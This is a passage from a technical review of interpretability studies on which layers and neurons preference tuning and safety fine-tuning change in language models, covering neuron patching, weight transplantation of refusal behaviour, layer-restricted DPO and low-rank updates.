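The existence of the four groups is also less informative than it looks, because selecting neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ guarantees the pattern of rises and falls. The value vectors barely changed, so $\Delta_i$ is approximately $(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}})(v_i \cdot w)$. When this is positive, the activation must have fallen if $v_i$ points in the toxic direction and risen if it points the other way. A similar selection would produce four such groups for almost any direction in the residual stream.

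Patching every MLP neuron at once, including those that moved towards toxicity, would measure how much of DPO's effect comes from the MLPs, but the published tables don't include this test. The attention heads also changed during DPO, and the study did not test their contribution.

Even so, this is strong evidence that the effect spreads across neurons. The obvious small set explained at most a quarter of the effect in any of the four models, and in three of them tens of thousands of positively active toxic-aligned neurons explained less than a tenth. A small set chosen by measured effect instead of alignment might explain more, but the researchers did not search for one. The extent of the spread is less certain. The preprint's abstract describes shifts across "all MLP neurons", but the wording in the published abstract is "a majority of MLP neurons".

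### What the figures show about depth

Shifts across many neurons could still all occur in a few layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, so four layers contain more than 57,000.

Yang and colleagues plotted the reductions and increases separately for each MLP layer. The net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers, then tended to grow towards the output, though less clearly in Gemma. About 14 layers in GPT-2 medium and about 22 in Llama and Mistral had a noticeable net change. The largest changes were in the late layers, rather than spread evenly or confined to a narrow middle band.

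They caution that the upward trend may partly reflect the probe, which they trained on the final layer. Models can represent toxicity differently at different depths, so the probe may miss a change in an early layer along a different direction.

The projection also measures only what a neuron writes directly along the probe direction. If the offset that Lee and colleagues found keeps a toxic neuron in layer 19 inactive, the projection attributes the whole reduction to layer 19. The measured reduction can therefore peak in later layers even if the offset comes from earlier ones.

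Their evidence about depth has a similar limit. Value vectors in many earlier layers changed in a way that fits the offset, but cosine similarity measures only the direction of a change, not how much each layer contributed. The location of the toxic neurons also varies between models. In GPT-2 medium the leading ones are in the second half of the network, whereas in Gemma-2-2B the neuron most aligned with the probe is in layer 4 of 26.

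The group patches cannot show whether a few layers are enough to lower toxicity, because each patch covered neurons in every layer. Patching all the MLP neurons in one layer at a time, and then in several neighbouring layers together, would show whether a narrow band of layers could reproduce the reduction.

### Why DPO might spread its changes

Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes over many weights because it penalizes drift from the original model. Each weight can then stay close to its original value, which preserves the model's other abilities. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, without such a penalty, mostly added a "wrapper" in the late layers.

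The explanation is plausible but untested. The penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so it does not directly prevent a large change in one place. Yang and colleagues used an additional penalty of this kind and chose its strength for each model to keep general language quality the same. Varying only the penalty's strength would show whether it causes the spread.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used the same toxicity pairs to train models so that a classifier could no longer distinguish the internal representations of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They report that their method, unlike DPO and the other baselines, made localised edits to neurons that encode toxicity. If so, training on these pairs need not produce a diffuse change, and the training objective affects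 how localised the change is. But their layer-by-layer comparison of methods covers a single prompt in GPT-2 small, so it is weak evidence about which layers change in general.

### Toxicity as a stand-in for preferences

The toxicity pairs are much simpler than ordinary preference data. In each pair, one response is the model's own continuation and the other is a version steered toward toxicity. Human comparisons mix helpfulness, accuracy, tone, length and safety, and often involve two responses the model would not have written. The toxicity prompts are fragments of Wikipedia articles rather than requests to an assistant, and the models had not been through SFT.

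This simplicity should make it easier to find a small set of responsible neurons, if one exists. The researchers generated the rejected responses by pushing GPT-2 along the same probe direction they used to find toxic neurons, yet those neurons did not explain the whole effect. The effect of training on a mixture of many preferences seems even less likely to depend on a handful of neurons. This reasoning does not extend to layers, because the toxicity studies never measured how much of the effect a few layers could reproduce.

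Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in other tasks with two opposing sides, such as biased and unbiased text, but have not tested this. Even toxicity is hard to capture with a single direction. When they split toxicity in GPT-2 medium into three directions, roughly obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, 74 per cent of neurons moved against toxicity along at least one direction and towards it along another. General preferences probably involve more than three directions, so whether a neuron helps or hinders would depend on which preference the researcher measured.

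## Copying the tuned weights of selected layers into the untuned model

The toxicity experiments did not show whether a few layers could reproduce the effects of tuning. Weight transplantation tests this directly by copying the tuned model's weights for some layers into the untuned model and leaving the other layers unchanged. The hybrid model can write its own responses, so the researcher can count how often it refuses harmful requests instead of only scoring existing texts.

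### What the copied layers compute on

If $S$ is the set of copied layers, and $T_l$ and $U_l$ again stand for layer $l$ of the tuned and untuned models, the hybrid computes

$$H_L \circ \cdots \circ H_1, \qquad H_l = \begin{cases} T_l & \text{if } l \in S,\\ U_l & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A copied layer computes on the output of the untuned layers below it, whereas a component patch still carries the influence of earlier tuned layers. In case C of the four-layer example, the tuned model needed both tuned layers, so copying either one alone transferred nothing. A layer may therefore still contribute to the tuned model's behavior even if copying it has no effect.

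Copying every layer from the first up to layer $k$ has the same effect as a full-stream patch at all positions, apart from the embedding weights that turn tokens into vectors. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of fine-tuned speech models, builds these hybrids at every possible boundary, and also the reverse, with pretrained lower layers and tuned upper ones. Both kinds of hybrid are cumulative, like full-stream patches. Copying only a block from the middle of the network avoids this accumulation, but it places tuned layers between untuned ones.

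### Transplanting refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari used transplants between pairs of models to find which weights make a model refuse harmful requests. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and a safety-tuned relative called saferlhf_ultra_sft.

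Both tuned models went through supervised safety training, so the results apply to preference tuning only by analogy. The Llama models are also less closely matched than they look, because the paper describes the tuned one as a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. If so, the copied weights also reflect Meta's own post-training, including DPO.

The harmful prompts came from the benchmarks TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The researchers kept only prompts that the tuned model refused and the untuned model answered, up to 30 per benchmark. They checked the hybrids' responses by hand. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 for each benchmark, in the order listed above.

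| Weights copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

Selecting prompts on which the models disagree sharpens the contrast but makes small counts hard to interpret. The researchers sampled responses with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6). If the untuned model refuses a certain kind of prompt one time in ten, most such prompts would pass the filter, and on a second run the same model would refuse about 3 out of 30. The copied weights might therefore have no part in a hybrid's 3 refusals. Rerunning the untuned model on the selected prompts would measure this baseline, but the paper reports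 no such run.

Copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. But the MLPs also have about 4 times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B (about 176 million compared with 42 million per layer), and about 7 times as many in the Qwen architecture of the RealSafe pair. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

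The layers that transferred refusals differed sharply between the pairs. In the Llama pair, copying the five middle layers transferred no refusals on any benchmark, while copying the first half of the network transferred 18, 2 and 10. Copying the second half alone transferred almost none. In the RealSafe pair, copying the second half worked at least as well as copying the first half on every benchmark.

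The researchers also built a larger test for the RealSafe pair, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts selected by the same rule. On the harmful prompts, copying the first, middle or last five layers transferred 8 refusals in each case, so the middle layers had no advantage. Copying the first half of the layers transferred 24 refusals, and copying the second half transferred 44. Copying the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals, compared with 8 for the attention weights.

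### Layers 8 to 11

To locate the effect more precisely, the researchers divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers, numbered from 0, and copied one block at a time. These are the refusals out of 30 for the RealSafe pair:

| MLP layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
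| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, the single-block tests produced only four refusals in total, three from layers 8 to 11 and one from layers 4 to 7.

Zong and colleagues then ran a greedy search for each pair and benchmark. Starting from the untuned model, the search repeatedly copies in whichever remaining block raises the number of refusals most, until all blocks have been copied. Layers 8 to 11 were copied first in all six searches. They conclude that the weights behind refusal are concentrated in the middle of the network, although these layers are closer to a third of the way up (relative depths of 0.32 to 0.43 in the RealSafe pair and 0.28 to 0.38 in the Llama pair).

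The margins were very small. On SGXSTest, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks in the RealSafe pair and with every other block in the Llama pair, where no block transferred any refusals. The search broke these ties by counting other safe answers. In the remaining four searches, layers 8 to 11 produced one more refusal than the next-best block.

Another of the paper's tests gives an idea of how much such counts vary by chance. The researchers copied in the RealSafe blocks in the orders from the three benchmarks and ran the resulting hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. Once all seven blocks were in place, the three hybrids had identical weights, but they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts.

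Layers 8 to 11 also came first on the larger test, with 13 refusals out of 100, ahead of 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 8 for layers 4 to 7. Luck alone probably doesn't explain seven first places in seven searches, even though the searches share two model pairs. But the full MLP stack transferred 61 refusals on the larger test, so the best block reproduced only about a fifth of its effect.

Within the block, layer 8 transferred the most refusals of any single layer in the RealSafe pair, with 3, 5 and 6 on the three benchmarks. Adding layer 9 lowered these counts to 2, 3 and 2. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone transferred more refusals than the whole block, which transferred 3. These counts are too low to establish that the effect is located in layer 8, but they make it a reasonable candidate for a larger experiment.

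### Why the blocks do not add up

The next table shows the number of refusals as the greedy search copied more blocks. The larger test used 100 prompts, and the others used 30 each.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
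| RealSafe, larger test | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | – |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

If blocks contributed independently, the refusals transferred by each block alone would add up to the total for the full MLP stack. On AdvBench, the individual RealSafe blocks transfer 47 refusals in total, but the full stack transfers 27. The individual Llama blocks transfer 1 in total, and the full stack transfers 17. The RealSafe blocks can partly substitute for one another, while the Llama blocks have little effect except in combination.

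*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) copied attention weights in four blocks of layers to find which blocks stopped a model from following misleading cues. It also notes that two blocks can each reproduce most of a fix, so their shares may add up to more than 100%.

Part of the Llama result could come from counting refusals instead of measuring how close the model is to refusing. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds 3, and each of eight blocks adds 0.5. Copying any single block then transfers no refusals, while copying all eight transfers all of them, even though the blocks' contributions to the score are additive. Measuring the difference in log-probability between a refusal and a compliant answer would detect these smaller shifts.

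In five of the six original searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusals, which a threshold doesn't explain. The largest falls were from 24 to 19 for RealSafe on TwinPrompt, after the search added layers 0 to 3, and from 8 to 4 for Llama on SGXSTest, after it added layers 20 to 23. Zong and colleagues argue that a block's value depends on which other blocks are already present. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which swapped blocks between base and SFT models in both directions, suggests that later layers are tightly coupled to their neighbours. A block of later layers could work poorly among layers from another model.

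Some of the falls may be due to chance. The drop from 64 to 61 on the larger test is well within the variation expected from sampling. The search also favours lucky results, because it keeps the best of several candidates at each step. Only one candidate remains at the last step, so the count is likely to fall there.

The order of the blocks depended on the benchmark too. After layers 8 to 11, the RealSafe searches chose layers 16 to 19 once and layers 20 to 23 twice. The three Llama searches chose three different blocks. A greedy search also measures each block's effect only in combination with the blocks chosen before it. It tests 28 of the 127 possible combinations of seven blocks. Testing all of them would let the researchers average each block's contribution over every order, which would be a much better basis for ranking the blocks.

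Copying the tuned weights could add needless refusals as well as appropriate ones. On the larger test, copying the full MLP stack made the model refuse 33 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with at most 7 for the attention weights or either half of the network. The researchers had selected these prompts to expose needless refusals, so 33 per cent is not a typical rate.

### Averaging one third of the layers after RLHF

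In an earlier experiment on RLHF itself, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried to reduce the loss of other abilities that often accompanies preference tuning. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on instructions and then applied RLHF, so their two checkpoints differ only by the RLHF stage. In their main RLHF method, they generated 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the response that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process.

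They divided the 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). In one part at a time, they mixed the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\tilde{\theta}^{[i]} = \alpha\,\theta^{[i]} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0^{[i]} .$$

Here $\theta_0^{[i]}$ and $\theta^{[i]}$ are the weights of part $i$ before and after RLHF. The other two parts kept their tuned weights. At $\alpha = 0$, this puts untuned layers into the tuned model, the reverse of Zong and colleagues' experiments.

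Mixing the input part raised both the reward and the scores on other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing the middle or output part produced different trade-offs between reward and these scores. Mixing the input part also improved both in models trained with DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

Moving the input layers partway back towards their old weights thus gave a higher reward than leaving them fully tuned. Some of RLHF's changes to these layers did not serve the objective, so the size of a layer's update is a poor guide to its contribution. The input layers may still matter, because a mixture retains part of their tuning. Each third of the network contains eight or nine layers, which is too coarse a division to distinguish a narrow middle band from a broad one.

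Lin and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because different tasks share simple features in the early layers, so averaging gives the model a more varied set of them. Their proof covers a simplified classifier with a single layer of features, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it for a transformer.

They also used the differences between parts to build better mixtures. They chose a separate ratio for each third to maximise the reward, while holding the average ratio fixed. For Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Splitting OpenLLaMA-3B into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three, which they attribute to overfitting.

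### Moving a copied region along the network

Researchers can test whether position matters by copying the same number of layers from different places in the network and comparing the results. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) copied a ten-layer window from an English-trained reasoning model into a French-trained one, at seven positions. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, ran a larger sweep on six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They copied six to nine neighbouring layers, depending on the model, from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one, moving the window two layers at a time.

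Before testing any transplants, the researchers chose one region in each model where reasoning training had most changed how the layers' representations related to one another. Copying this region raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Copying other regions of the same width that did not overlap it lowered accuracy on average, so position mattered. In five of the six models, the chosen region differed from a central window, and it did better than that window in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

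In a separate sweep on OLMo 3 7B, the researchers copied seven-layer windows of weights from the end of supervised reasoning training into the pretrained model. Ten of the 13 window positions raised accuracy, with the largest gain, 11.5 points, from layers 22 to 28. Moving the window up two layers, to layers 24 to 30, lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Testing only one or two positions could therefore have given a misleading picture of the late layers.

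Lee, Yu and colleagues also swapped layers 13 to 18 between a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the original. The medical layers raised the original's accuracy on medical questions from 63.2 to 69.6 per cent. Putting the original layers into the medical model changed its accuracy from 73.0 to 73.8 per cent, which is within sampling error. The medical layers could transfer some of the skill even though the medical model did not depend on them. Zong and colleagues copied weights only into untuned models, so the equivalent test for refusal, replacing layers 8 to 11 of the safety-tuned models with the untuned layers, remains to be done.

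## Preference training restricted to some layers

A researcher can freeze most of the network and run preference tuning on the remaining layers, rather than copy weights from a fully tuned model. If the results match those of full tuning, training those layers is sufficient to produce them, but full tuning may not rely on the same layers.

A two-layer example shows how a layer can be sufficient when trained alone but contribute little when all layers are trained. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be adjustable weights in a lower and an upper layer, both starting at zero, and let the preference margin rise by $w_1 + 3w_2$. Training minimises the squared distance from a target rise of 4. When gradient descent can change both weights, $w_2$ moves three times as fast as $w_1$, so $w_1$ ends at 0.4 and $w_2$ at 1.2. The upper layer then contributes 3.6 of the rise and the lower layer 0.4, a tenth of the total.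 If a researcher freezes the upper layer, $w_1$ climbs to 4 and training still reaches the target.

A poor result is ambiguous too. The chosen layers may be unable to carry the change, or the training settings may not suit them.

### The bottom layer against the top

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then ran DPO on only the lowest one or three layers, or only the highest one or three. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates in percentages, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

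| Layers trained with DPO | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 2.83 | 2.00 | 3.06 | 3.60 |
| Top 1 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 8.20 |
| Top 3 | 1.85 | 4.70 | 4.05 | 10.40 |
| Bottom 1 | 9.49 | 9.80 | 14.94 | 24.80 |
| Bottom 3 | 9.24 | 11.70 | 16.38 | 25.30 |
| All | 11.44 | 11.60 | 20.16 | 26.20 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training the bottom layer alone produced 77 per cent of the gain from full DPO in the 3B model and 69 per cent in the 8B model. Training the top layer alone produced 8 and 6 per cent. On Arena-Hard, training the bottom layer produced 81 and 94 per cent of the full gain, and training the top layer produced about a fifth.

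The gap between bottom and top is large in both models. But Zhu and colleagues did not train any middle layers, so the results can't show whether DPO works better on the bottom layer than on the middle.

Their claim to match full fine-tuning is based on a different experiment, in which they added a new layer below the existing ones. They copied the model's first layer, set the copy's output weights to zero so it initially passed its input through unchanged, and trained only the copy. It scored 20.45 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 in the 8B model and 11.53 per cent in the 3B model, about the same as full DPO. The added layer also matched full DPO in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

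The added layer did not match full DPO on every ability. MT-Bench scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. On the follow-ups, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.80 after full DPO but only 6.70 with the added layer, below the SFT model's 7.01. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Full DPO used the same data without such a drop, so restricting training to one layer may have made the problem worse.

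Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, report the same comparison of top and bottom layers for Llama-3.1-8B. All the figures are identical to those in the earlier paper, whose three authors also co-wrote this one, so this is the same experiment published again rather than a replication.

### Why a change at the bottom can be enough

Let $h$ be the residual stream after the first layer and $G$ the function that the frozen layers above it compute. Training the first layer replaces $G(h)$ with

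$$G(h + \delta),$$

where the change $\delta$ depends on the text. The error signal passes back through $G$ on its way to the first layer, so training finds a $\delta$ to which the frozen layers respond by favouring the preferred answer. Every later layer can react to this change, and attention can carry it from the prompt to each token of the response.

A trained bottom layer could affect the frozen layers above it much as an instruction in a prompt does. Adding "explain your reasoning" to a prompt changes a model's answer without changing its weights, because the layers process different input. The trained layer could add comparable information to the vector at every token. This works only if the frozen layers can already produce the desired kind of answer, which is plausible after pretraining and SFT.

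The top layer has less influence because its output goes directly to the matrix that scores the next token, so no later layer can compute anything from its change. It can still reweight what the lower layers have collected, which may be enough for a simple objective. For example, EleutherAI's GPT-2 model learned to write negative film reviews when only its last two layers were trained.

These results don't conflict with the small early-layer effects that Chaudhury found in Llama-3.2-1B, since full tuning may rely little on a bottom layer even if training that layer alone could have produced the change.

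Zhu and colleagues describe the added layer as mapping "unaligned" token vectors to "aligned" ones. They support this with a two-dimensional plot of the vectors before and after the layer. The plot shows that the vectors moved, but not which part of the movement affects preferences.

### Learning rate and number of parameters

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can reverse the result of a comparison between restricted and full training. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with two learning rates and two values of $\beta$, the constant in the DPO loss. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

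| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Added bottom layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 20.66 | 12.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 17.53 | 25.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.000005 | 19.94 | 6.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.0000005 | 25.74 | 26.94 |

Training one layer works much better than full training at the higher rate. Full training wins at the lower rate, but only narrowly when $\beta$ is 0.005. Someone who tested only the higher rate could conclude that training every layer is harmful.

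One likely reason is that full training moves many more parameters at each step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales its updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. If each of 28 layers shifts the margin by 0.1 in one step, training them all together at the same rate shifts it by 2.8. A rate that suits one layer can therefore be too high for the whole network.

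The choice of settings also affects the comparison of bottom and top layers. Zhu and colleagues searched over several settings for full DPO but report the restricted runs at only one, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and $\beta = 0.01$. The added layer in Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.66 per cent at that setting and 20.45 per cent after a search. The original bottom layer's 14.94 per cent might also rise with better settings.

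The fixed learning rate may have hurt the top layer more. In the 8B model, training only that layer gave an MT-Bench score of 5.67, while the SFT model scored 6.99 on first questions and 6.43 on follow-ups. Training lowered the score, possibly because the learning rate was too high for the top layer. Training each end of the network at several learning rates would show how much of the gap remains.

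Parameter count can't explain the gap between the ends of the network, because all layers in Llama-3.1-8B are the same size. It matters more when comparing one layer with the whole network, since the added layer in Qwen2.5-7B has 222 million parameters, about 3 per cent of the number in full training. Zhu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which reached 22.04 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with 19 million parameters and 24.97 per cent with 308 million, close to the added layer's 25.74 per cent. LoRA normally spreads its parameters through the network, so training a small number of parameters can work well whether they are in one layer or many.

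Adding more than one layer at the bottom did not help either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.66 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with one added layer, 14.27 per cent with two and 14.78 per cent with three. Zhu and colleagues kept the training settings the same, and the extra layers may have needed a lower learning rate.

### Training blocks at different depths

In their original experiments for *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) divided the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat into thirds and ran DPO on one third at a time, with LoRA adapters in the attention weights. They expected the lower third to govern grammar, the middle third local coherence, and the upper third factual accuracy and reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, judged pairs of responses. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won minus the share it lost.

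| Block trained | Grammar and fluency | Coherence and logic | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Upper third | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

The results give little support to this assignment of qualities to layers. Training any third improved grammar far more than the other qualities, and the upper third did best on grammar, which the researchers had assigned to the lower third. It is also unclear which model the scores are measured against. The text describes them as wins over all-layer DPO, but a chart caption gives the opponent as "the Full-DPO or baseline".

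A rewritten version from 2026 uses better controls and drops the claim that each third has its own function. Zhang and Dong trained nine-layer windows in Qwen2.5-7B and 11-layer windows in Llama-3.1-8B, again with LoRA in the attention weights. Each run used 10,000 preference pairs from the Anthropic data. They repeated each run with three random seeds and measured the DPO loss on 300 held-out pairs.

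The loss starts at 0.693 because the model is still identical to its reference. Training adapters in every layer lowered it to 0.674 in Qwen and 0.655 in Llama. The next table gives each window's reduction as a percentage of the all-layer reduction, calculated from the reported losses. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Qwen2.5-7B layers | Share of reduction | Llama-3.1-8B layers | Share of reduction |
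|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 7 | 0–10 | 60 |
| 3–11 | 20 | 3–13 | 90 |
| 6–14 | 45 | 6–16 | 97 |
| 9–17 | 70 | 9–19 | 91 |
| 10–18 | 85 | 11–21 | 79 |
| 13–21 | 94 | 14–24 | 53 |
| 16–24 | 64 | 17–27 | 28 |
| 19–27 | 41 | 21–31 | 30 |

In both models, LoRA adapters in about a third of the layers can therefore achieve nearly the same effect as adapters in every layer, provided they are in the right place. The best window covers relative depths of 0.50 to 0.79 in Qwen and 0.22 to 0.53 in Llama. These windows are broad and overlap heavily with their neighbours, so the curves can't identify a decisive layer within them.

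The training was also light. Even with adapters in every layer, the trained Qwen model favoured the preferred response more than the reference model did on only 59 per cent of held-out pairs. Training a small window of layers might be enough for such a small change but not for a larger one.

To separate the effect of position from that of parameter count, Zhang and Dong spread the middle third's parameter budget over all layers by giving each adapter a lower rank. The spread adapters achieved 40 per cent of the full reduction in loss in Qwen and 64 per cent in Llama, compared with 85 and 79 per cent for the middle third. Concentrating a fixed number of parameters in the middle therefore lowered the loss more than spreading them across all layers. All runs used the same learning rate, so the result may partly reflect how well that rate suited each arrangement.

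A lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared responses to 1,000 prompts and preferred the middle-third version to the spread version in Qwen, by a net 8 percentage points. In Llama, it preferred the spread version by the same margin, and GPT-5.5 agreed. Both judges also preferred training every layer in Llama to training layers 9 to 19, by 6 and 8 points. In a blinded comparison of 120 prompts per model, all-layer training received more human votes in both models, but the difference was within sampling error. The annotators were the paper's authors, and they read the responses in Chinese translation.

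The reduction in loss from training only the middle third of layers also varied with model size. It was 72 per cent of the all-layer reduction in Qwen2.5-3B and 96 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. However, the judge's ratings did not clearly differ between middle-third and all-layer training at either size.

The result for Qwen's lowest layers seems to contradict the added-layer experiment, in which one layer at the bottom of Qwen2.5-7B matched full DPO. But the added layer included an MLP and had 222 million trainable parameters, whereas the LoRA window had 3.2 million, all in attention. The experiments also used different preference data, training settings and measures of success. A much fairer test of position would train complete layers at several depths, one at a time, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

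### Middle segments in supervised fine-tuning

Training only part of the network has a similar advantage in SFT. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes experiments on OLMo 2 models split into five equal segments, with LoRA adapters placed only in selected segments. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, training one segment of the 7B model gave an accuracy of 0.375, compared with 0.28 for LoRA in every layer. In the 13B and 32B models, the best arrangements beat LoRA in every layer by only 0.03.

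The paper calls the winning segment in the 7B model "upper-middle", but by its own coding that segment is the second fifth from the bottom. It also compares several arrangements with a single baseline, which favours the best arrangement, and it describes the number of trainable parameters inconsistently. The paper deliberately excludes RLHF and DPO, so its result applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

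The SFT study also shows that the best part of a model to train may not be the part that ordinary training changes most. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13B model, its attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. But in an experiment on toxic language, where they trained one tenth of the same model at a time, accuracy was highest when they trained the fifth tenth (0.477) and lowest when they trained the last (0.382).

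### What a fully trained model depends on

To find out which layers full preference tuning uses, a researcher has to train every layer and then intervene on the resulting model. Zhang and Dong did this with one of their all-layer runs for each model, either removing the trained adapters from one third of the network or keeping only that third's adapters.

The table compares these tests with training the same block alone. All figures are percentages of the reduction in DPO loss from all-layer training. The last column shows how much of that reduction was lost when the block's adapters were removed. The blocks trained alone are the closest available windows, which are off by one layer for Qwen's lower third and Llama's upper third.

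| Block | Trained alone | Only this block kept | Lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, lower | 7 | 16 | −3 |
| Qwen, middle | 85 | 77 | 69 |
| Qwen, upper | 41 | 29 | 21 |
| Llama, lower | 60 | 50 | 27 |
| Llama, middle | 79 | 65 | 39 |
| Llama, upper | 30 | 13 | 5 |

The middle third ranks first in every column, so in these models the layers that suffice when trained alone are also the ones the trained model depends on most. This is better evidence for the middle layers than restricted training alone could provide. The comparison also isolates preference training, since the untrained and trained versions differ only by DPO.

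The dependence on the middle adapters is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, where removing them eliminates 39 per cent of the improvement. The lower third achieves 60 per cent of the improvement when trained alone, but the fully trained model depends less on it, since removing its adapters eliminates only 27 per cent, a loss within sampling error. The shares for blocks kept alone add up to 121 per cent in Qwen and 127 per cent in Llama, which suggests that the blocks partly duplicate one another.

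The ranking changes when answer quality is the measure. Qwen3-Max rated Llama's responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the lower third's adapters reduced the average rating by 0.45, while removing the middle third's reduced it by only 0.03, within sampling error. Removing the adapters in layers 9 to 19 reduced it by 0.26, although these layers share nine of their eleven layers with the middle third, layers 11 to 21. Some of these losses may come from a mismatch among the remaining adapters, which were trained together with the removed ones. The tests also don't cover the MLPs, because the adapters changed only attention weights.

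## Why a low-rank change need not sit in few layers

The number of directions a fine-tuning change uses is independent of the number of layers it affects. LoRA, for example, can change every layer while altering each weight matrix along only a few directions, whereas freezing a layer prevents any change to its weights. Several studies report that preference tuning or reinforcement learning uses few directions, but this does not show that the change is confined to a narrow band of layers. One of these studies places the change near the end of the network.

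### Rank and singular values

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector. Tuning adds an update $\Delta W$, which changes the output by $\Delta W x$. Take two small updates:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Update $A$ changes all four weights but has rank one, because it can only move the output along the direction (2, 1). It moves the output by (6, 3) for the input (1, 1) and leaves it unchanged for the input (2, −1). Update $B$ changes only two weights, but it can move the output in any direction, so it has rank two.

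Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece of the singular value decomposition maps the input direction $v_i$ to the output direction $u_i$, both of length 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that piece, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. $A$ has singular values of 5 and 0, so its rank is 1.

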